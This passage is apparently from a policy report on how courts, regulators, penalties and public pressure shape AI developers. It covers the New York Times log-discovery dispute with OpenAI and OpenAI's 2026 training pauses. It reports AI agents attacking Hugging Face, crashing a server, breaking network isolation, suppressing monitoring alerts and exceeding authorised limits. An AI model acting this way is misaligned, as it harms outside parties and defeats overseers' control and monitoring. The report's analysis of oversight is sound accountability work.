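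Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Hawley will then lose his chairmanship, and Casar's party will be able to subpoena records that he could only request. A committee can publish what it obtains. It can also question witnesses in public, which can produce admissions that aren't in any document, as Jason Kwon's testimony in Australia did.

### The New York Times case and users' chats

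Newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have obtained far more of its stored logs than any safety investigator is known to have seen. The New York Times sued in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had copied millions of the newspaper's articles to train its models, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, which gave them a legal reason to request users' chats. They first requested them in May and June 2024.

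Many of the details come from a July 2026 motion by the publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Much of their evidence is blacked out in the public version. According to the motion, OpenAI keeps chats in searchable form for 30 days, then deletes or compresses them. In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep its output logs, including those that contained their articles. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the chats that contained those articles.

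On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. According to her ruling in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Wang also understood OpenAI to argue that losing the deleted chats would not matter because they were much like the others. District Judge Sidney Stein left her order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used them to infringe copyright.

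Millions of people with no part in the case could no longer permanently delete their chats. But a narrower order could have protected them only if OpenAI could tell which chats were relevant, and the publishers now say it could. If they are right, OpenAI's answer helped bring about the broad order it criticised. In the autumn of 2025, the court ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats.

### Producing 20 million logs

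The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million chats but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

Both judges thought that chats without copied articles were relevant too. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the original. Ordinary chats can help show whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading a newspaper.

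Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but found it sufficiently protected because the sample was a small fraction of all the chats, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the sample. OpenAI still calls the demand an invasion of privacy. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

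Another court had already made Anthropic produce five million samples in a case brought by music publishers. OpenAI argued that each of those samples was a single prompt with its answer, and that complete conversations reveal much more about a person. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* quotes OpenAI comparing the difference to overhearing a whole conversation instead of a five-second fragment. The comparison is fair, since a user may give a name in one message and describe an illness ten messages later. But investigators often need whole conversations, because a single answer can look harmless without the messages that led to it.

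OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang counted 15.4 million logs, so each had over 1,200 redactions on average, and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, about 20 months after the publishers first asked for output logs.

### The sampling dispute

Twenty million chats are enough for most statistical purposes if OpenAI selects them at random, but the publishers say it didn't keep to the agreed sample. It replaced about a million of the selected chats because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. These replacements make up nearly 9% of the sample, which the publishers round up to 10%.

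Replacing chats can distort an estimate much more than chance does. Suppose 18 million of the 20 million original chats remain, and 9,000 of them copy a news article. That suggests a total of 10,000 in the full 20 million, with an uncertainty from chance of only about 2%. But this estimate assumes that the two million missing chats copied articles at the same rate as the rest. If they did so ten times as often, they would include 10,000 cases, and the true total would be 19,000. Nobody can tell from the remaining chats whether the missing ones were different.

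The publishers also discovered that OpenAI already had a much larger collection. By June 2023, it had gathered 78 million chats and removed identifying details from them for Project Giraffe, its internal work on reproduced text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying. The figure matches the 78 million chats plus another 10 million that the motion describes. OpenAI later said that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million since April 2025.

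These older chats can't replace the disputed sample. The publishers say that, apart from one late addition, only the sample includes chats in which ChatGPT looked up their articles online to answer a question.

### Duties to preserve evidence

In US federal courts, a company's duty to preserve evidence starts when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if no judge has ordered it to keep anything. It must then suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant records. If it loses electronic records that it should have kept and can't replace them, the judge can take steps to repair the harm to the other side. If it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company.

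A judge can also sanction a company that disobeys an order to produce or preserve records, by treating disputed facts as proven or barring the company from using certain evidence. In their July motion, the publishers asked the court to find that OpenAI's logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying, and to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats, many of them after Wang's order, and spent two years hiding its ability to search its data.

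OpenAI denies breaching the order or misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). It says the publishers have built their case on routine disputes over evidence (Mealey's, 2026, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*). OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions in March, and no ruling on the July motion appears to be public. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a decision on whether the main copyright claims need a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

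Some of the criticism comes from Wang herself, who found that OpenAI's main witness came to his first deposition poorly prepared. But the most serious charge, that OpenAI knowingly deceived the court, is still only the publishers' claim. A record outside OpenAI's control would help settle the dispute over deletions. The tamper-evident logs described earlier would also help if OpenAI had published their fingerprints at the time.

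Sanctions for deleting records are less useful to people who need to know what a model did than to litigants seeking damages. A court can award a newspaper damages by assuming that deleted chats contained copied articles, but a safety investigator can't use a similar assumption to work out which systems an agent entered or how to prevent it from doing so again.

### What the public gets to see

Most material from a lawsuit stays between the parties, but some becomes public when they use it in court. In September, newly unsealed filings in the Times case included a message in which Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive", according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*. Outsiders had no other obvious way to learn that an OpenAI executive held this view.

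OpenAI recently failed to keep a user's chats secret in another case. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police. The province is among those suing the company for negligence. On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that her ChatGPT chats be made largely public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

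The judge rejected OpenAI's arguments about a Canadian police investigation, privacy in British Columbia, and a US law on stored communications. She allowed redactions only of a name and of instructions for making explosives or other weapons. The complaints were due on the public record on 8 December. Outsiders could then use chats that would normally have stayed in OpenAI's files to judge how ChatGPT treated a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

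### The limits of compulsory demands

Requesters often don't know what a record is called or that it exists. The publishers first saw the word "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms. When they asked for one of the project's datasets a year later, OpenAI's lawyer told them they were mistaken about its contents. They say they got a proper explanation only in April 2026, when the court made OpenAI's witness testify again. Hawley and the European Commission have partly avoided this problem by asking for all incidents, but a company can more easily interpret a broad request narrowly or leave something out by accident.

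The legal basis for a demand also limits what the requester can get. A copyright claim can give publishers access to millions of customers' chats, but it doesn't entitle them to transcripts of unreleased agents. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack seems more likely to reach those transcripts, because the state's lawyers could argue that they are central to the case. Privilege can still protect records that explain a company's conduct. OpenAI deleted two datasets of pirated books before the copyright cases began, and the court eventually let it keep its lawyers' messages about the deletion private, according to JD Supra's *IP Hot Topic*.

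Courts can move faster when evidence is at risk. Schliep (2026) reported in *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* that in October a judge told OpenAI to speed up some of its production in a trade-secret case brought by Apple, calling Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken". But even a prompt inquiry can fall behind new releases, and customers may be using a different model by the time officials read a transcript. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the ten weeks between the European Commission's first questions and its next ones.

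Officials and judges also need technical help to challenge a company's account of its own systems. In the Times case, an OpenAI employee swore that the company had no existing way to search a large set of logs for particular content and would need to build a costly new system. The publishers hired experts but still took years to obtain testimony that they say disproves this. A judge can appoint a neutral expert to examine such claims early. The European Commission has its 60-member scientific panel, but the members advise on risks part-time and can't replace staff who can run a model and search its logs.

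Some useful records were never made. OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in its chat logs. A judge can make a company keep existing records and answer questions about them, but discovery doesn't normally require it to create new ones. A developer that doesn't log its agents' internal runs can truthfully answer a subpoena for the transcripts by saying it has none.

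## How penalties, contracts and public pressure change a developer's decisions

A developer that keeps no transcripts of its agents' runs saves money and avoids awkward questions. It has little reason to start keeping them unless a regulator, a customer or somebody else gives it more to lose by not doing so.

### When a fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

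chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by skipping safety assessments that it promised in its framework. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the developer would come out $49 million ahead even if the state were certain to catch it and penalize it for one violation. The penalties would exceed the gain only if the state proved more than 50 violations. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, it would take more than 500 violations for the expected penalties to exceed the gain.

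The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the turnover is $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, which outweighs the gain once the chance of getting caught exceeds

$50 million / $1.2 billion ≈ 4.2%

But regulators don't always impose the maximum. If the developer expected a fine of a tenth of that, the chance would have to exceed 42%. A fine also deters less if it arrives after years of litigation. To a company that earns 20% a year on its money, $1.2 billion in three years is worth about $694 million today, which raises the required chance from 4.2% to 7.2%.

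When penalties apply per violation, the total depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). IBTimes UK reports that the penalty would apply separately to each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so each violation would cost them $5,000 in total. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. Reaching $50 million would require 10,000 violations, which might happen if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement about safety.

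The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This would remove the gain when the state catches the misconduct, but a company that sometimes escapes detection would still profit on average. The court orders that the state is seeking could matter more. If an order delayed our hypothetical developer's next model by 30 days, at a cost of $5 million a day, and the bad publicity drove away customers worth $200 million, the developer would lose $350 million. SB 53's $1 million fine would add little, bringing the total to $351 million. At that level, a 14% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter the developer.

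This reasoning applies better to deliberate violations than to accidents. OpenAI chose how closely to monitor its agents, even though it did not decide to attack Hugging Face, and it has acknowledged that its monitors of written reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. A penalty can influence decisions about monitoring, but it can also encourage developers to log less so that they are less likely to get caught. To prevent this, a regulator would have to penalise missing records about as heavily as the misconduct they might have revealed.

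### Market access and purchasing

A government can also keep a product off its market. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, xAI's chatbot, after a scandal over sexualised deepfakes of women and children, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. A ban immediately cuts the developer's revenue, but it also takes the product away from people who did nothing wrong. The article casts doubt on whether such complete bans meet the international requirement that restrictions on expression be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is easier to defend on those grounds because the Commission must first identify a serious risk.

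A government can write its own terms into its contracts with developers. For example, it could refuse to buy from a developer unless it keeps its logs for two years and lets an assessor inspect its internal models. But a government can also use this power to weaken a developer's safeguards.

In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the US government's use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense then classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts. Just Security reports that some commentators saw this as political retaliation and possibly unconstitutional. The department was using its leverage to get fewer limits on its own use of a model. The public knew little about that use. People were already praising Anthropic's stand when it emerged that the military had used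 Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

Competition seems to have changed Anthropic's decisions more than the department did. In February, the company largely dropped its promise not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of governments changing a developer's plans, and it involved no fine or ban. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. The Attorneys General of both states supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy them before it could restructure to attract more investment. It originally proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*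 (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after prompting by the two Attorneys General, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The nonprofit kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders.

Both officials had an interest in presenting the result as a success. Bonta says in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office negotiated concessions to protect charitable assets, prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in California. But the change of plan is on record, and on 27 October the company signed an agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Together, the two states' agreements contain 20 concessions.

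The most important rule for safety is that the directors of OpenAI's corporation may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or stop a release. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

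In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Outsiders rarely get sworn testimony about actual releases, but he didn't name the models or give the reasons for the delays. The committee also had the power to delay releases before the 2025 agreements, so the two Attorneys General may have preserved a working safeguard rather than created one.

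In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, reviewed the company's compliance with 20 commitments. Two nonprofits, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, wrote the review. They judged that OpenAI had kept five commitments and presumed it had kept eight more, mostly because they had no sign of a breach. They rated three as potentially broken and one as partly kept, and could not yet judge the other three.

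| Commitment | Finding in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors | Kept |
| The safety committee can require safeguards and halt releases | Kept, on the basis of Kolter's testimony |
| Company and nonprofit leaders meet the Attorneys General regularly | Presumed kept; nothing about the meetings is public |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially broken, in view of the Hugging Face attack |
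| The corporation gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially broken; no sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Most of the corporation's directors are independent | Potentially broken; several have business ties to OpenAI |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Undecided; the deadline was in late October |
| The corporation publishes an annual report on its mission | Undecided; the first was due soon |

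The review found no definite breach, and its phrase "potentially broken" sometimes reflects little more than suspicion. The Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI made bad safety decisions, but not that its directors made them to please shareholders. An investigator would need the board's papers to establish that. A more practical criticism is that the committee consists of part-time directors, and the review found no public evidence of anyone employed to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. If the committee depends on the company for information, it has much the same problem as other outsiders.

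OpenAI has since met one of the undecided commitments. On 9 September, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board and the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that critics published a year after the agreement, counts the commitment as met but notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

An official whose approval a company needs has the most leverage before granting it. Now that the restructuring is complete, the Attorneys General can go to court over a breach, but they can no longer withhold consent. Bonta's November lawsuit names the nonprofit as a defendant and relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. Under the agreements, the nonprofit must give both offices 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in who controls OpenAI or a reduction in its own rights, so they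 would have another chance to influence the decision. California can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which could help it judge technical claims.

Meta has gone further in one narrow area by setting up an Oversight Board whose decisions about individual posts are binding on the company. When Meta removed an anti-scam video by the Taiwanese authorities, the board overruled it and Meta restored the video. The Just Security writer, a founding member of the board, wants AI companies to accept similar bodies. But Meta is the board's only source of funding, and the board's broader recommendations aren't binding. Restoring a video is also a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a model, so Meta's compliance is limited evidence of what an AI developer would accept.

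### Employees

Employees have leverage because a developer can't easily replace them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Staff pressure can work against oversight, as it did at OpenAI, where employees defeated the board members whose job was to oversee the chief executive.

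The biggest recent letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, all working at companies that build advanced models. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

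The number of signatories soon rose to 1,224, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. It is hard to tell from this how much pressure the letter put on the companies, because it may express what they already wanted from the government, in this case help with a problem that no company can solve alone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought its wording far too soft for the dangers involved. thezvi replied that a stronger letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter committed no developer to a particular action, and its main influence was probably to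 make the subject respectable.

The effects of resignations are even harder to trace. A researcher who leaves can speak more freely and may embarrass the company, but also loses access to its records and any say in its internal debates. No safety researcher's departure from OpenAI in 2026 appears to have caused a specific, publicly documented change in the company's decisions.

### Investors, insurers and customers

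Investors have changed a developer's decisions, though in the best example they pushed for commercial growth. In 2025, SoftBank led a $40 billion investment round in OpenAI that could have shrunk to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI needed a deal with the Attorneys General to restructure, and they could extract concessions partly because investors had set this deadline.

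A stock listing gives outsiders other kinds of leverage. The company has to describe its important risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue its directors for ignoring its social purpose, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed, $2 million worth. Anthropic's corporate purpose, for example, is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). Even a fairly small fund could bring a case against a listed developer over a purpose like this, but it would be hard to win because the law gives directors wide discretion to balance profit against their other aims.

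OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. *OpenAI Report Card* says that ten state Attorneys General have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews prospectuses, to examine Altman's business dealings. He holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A prospectus may reveal much more about these stakes than about safety, because securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. OpenAI might not have to disclose an incident that harmed nobody and cost the company nothing, even if it revealed a lot about a model.

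Just Security also cites a study of 52 listed US companies, which found that those with formal accountability structures had less volatile share prices. This finding might encourage investors to ask for better oversight, but stable companies may be more likely to set up such structures in the first place.

Insurers do not seem to have made a leading AI developer change a safety decision in any publicly documented case. Customers have reversed at least one product decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it to paying users within days because so many people complained. However, critics considered GPT-4o too eager to please. Customers can press a developer only about products they use, and most cannot judge how it tests an unreleased agent.

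### Data centres and local voters

Residents can influence developers by opposing their data centres. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 data centre projects, valued at $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026). In November, voters in ten states backed limits on data centres or rejected proposals that favoured them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (InfoCom, 2026).

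Two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to avoid non-disclosure agreements with public officials, consult residents while plans could still change, and publish each site's water and electricity use. The company told Bass it had worked on the announcement for months, so the longer campaign is a better explanation for the promises than the election, which might explain only the attention they received. OpenAI said some of the measures came from conversations with residents and officials in Georgia, Ohio and Texas, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, conceded that opposition might delay some projects.

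The promises cover only new sites that OpenAI will own and operate, not those where it rents capacity, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI can still protect trade secrets and competitively sensitive information. Even so, residents worried about their bills would have obtained annual electricity figures that would also help people worried about AI, including researchers who now estimate a site's computing power from its cooling fans.

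### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its training twice in 2026. The sequence of events, much of it taken from Not For Private Gain, helps to test whether campaigners for slower development deserve credit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | Agents crash an internal server; OpenAI patches it and resumes cyber evaluations |
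| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI says its agents were responsible |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish their letter |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards and steps to slow training |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| Early September | California announces an investigation; Senator Josh Hawley begins his inquiry |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models |

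In August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, development should stop at that level, so this existing promise may have contributed to the slowdown. But the promise seems to have constrained the company only loosely, since the framework did not specify the safeguards for a Critical model and OpenAI restarted its largest run before adding them.

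A security failure is the simplest explanation for when the September pause started. OpenAI dates the pause from the day an internal model broke through its network isolation. Outsiders did not yet know about the breach, so they could not have demanded a response to it.

Public pressure doesn't fully explain why OpenAI responded with a pause. The company also had signs in late June and early July that agents were misbehaving, but it carried on. By September it had been through a public scandal and faced several investigations, but it also knew much more about what its agents could do, and its models had improved. Public pressure probably made OpenAI quicker to stop, but a company that had only learned from July's mistake might have done the same.

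Commercial motives could also explain OpenAI's conduct. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI, in an essay published on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, said the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Rivals that kept training could catch up, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep the pause short. But a second attack on another company could have done more damage to OpenAI, especially with a stock listing ahead. The essay also argues for shared limits that would keep more cautious companies from losing ground. OpenAI therefore had reasons to draw attention to both its caution and the resulting disadvantage.

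The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up a product for safety reasons in the same weeks as it paused training. But the report appeared while the company was under intense scrutiny. OpenAI has also since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it may have skipped a version that a better one was about to replace. Outsiders can't tell how much either consideration mattered without the test results and the record of who decided what.

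Dated internal messages would be the best evidence on all these decisions. If staff proposed a pause on 20 September because a monitor had failed, and executives approved it within hours, the security explanation would be much stronger. If they first discussed Hawley or the prospectus, outside pressure would be a stronger explanation. Minutes of the Safety and Security Committee would also help, because no public record shows whether the committee took part.

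### Counter-pressure

Developers also put pressure on the people who try to influence them. In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) sent the state a letter asking it to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, the company wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in favour of adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The scandal may have changed OpenAI's position, but supporting a stricter law requires nothing of a company until the law passes. OpenAI may also prefer a law to voluntary promises because a law would bind its competitors too.

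Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain" AI development, spent millions on at least 48 congressional races in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave $50 million. OpenAI says the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework, but a critic from a rival group told Reuters that industry leaders were offering "lip service" to regulation. The Brockmans reportedly withdrew a pledge of another $25 million in September, which might mean donors are sensitive to public opinion too.

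Spending on this scale can affect legislators who never receive any of it. A legislator who expects to face a well-funded opponent after voting for an audit law may vote against it, and outsiders will see the vote but not the reason for it.

Court procedure can also burden small groups. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about SB 53 and OpenAI's restructuring. The company also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit and said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Parties to a lawsuit may investigate such links, but a group with a handful of employees can spend weeks answering even a justified request. Calvin also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review, which is relevant when weighing its criticisms.

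A developer can punish an assessor more quietly by not inviting it back. There seems to be no public case of a leading developer ending an assessor's access because of a harsh report, but a developer wouldn't have to give its reason. METR has admitted that concern about future access affected some of its judgements in the Hugging Face report.

A government may also be reluctant to penalize an industry whose money it depends on. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a multi-billion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but the state's dependence may still affect how hard it presses for a remedy that would slow the company down.

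### Whether pressure punishes candour

Developers object that the company that discloses the most gets the most criticism. California's lawsuit partly supports this objection. Its figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI itself. The Associated Press reports that the complaint also uses OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and the company's research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor that reads the complaint may decide to search its own records less thoroughly.

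The complaint quotes a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), where Christiano, writing about the whole industry, says he hopes to reduce the risk. People who join a developer to improve it may become more guarded if its opponents can use their warnings in court.

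Not all of OpenAI's troubles stem from its honesty. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the allegation is true, the state is partly punishing a lack of candour. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

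The incentive to conceal an incident depends on what happens to companies that get caught. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer $20 million in bad publicity and legal trouble. If it conceals the incident, it has a 10% chance of exposure, after which it pays the same $20 million plus a penalty L for the concealment. Disclosure is cheaper if

$20 million < 0.1 × ($20 million + L), or L > $180 million

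Protecting developers that report problems promptly would make disclosure less costly for them. If prompt reporting cost a developer only $5 million, a concealment penalty of more than $30 million would be enough to deter concealment. US aviation has used such a scheme since the 1970s. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

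An AI version of aviation's incident-reporting scheme could spare a developer fines for an incident it reported within, say, three days, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. The scheme should exclude deliberate violations, and probably repeated ones, because a developer could otherwise treat reporting as permission to continue. Anonymity would work less well than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies run thousands of agents at once, so an engineer at a competitor might recognise the company from a one-paragraph report.

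Critics can reduce the problem without waiting for a law by reporting how hard each developer looked. Anthropic found four break-ins after searching about 481 million transcripts. If a competitor searched a thousand and found none, outsiders would have much less reason for confidence, but a headline comparing four with zero would make the competitor look safer. Christiano asks the public to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That would help here too, if outsiders can verify how many transcripts each developer searched.
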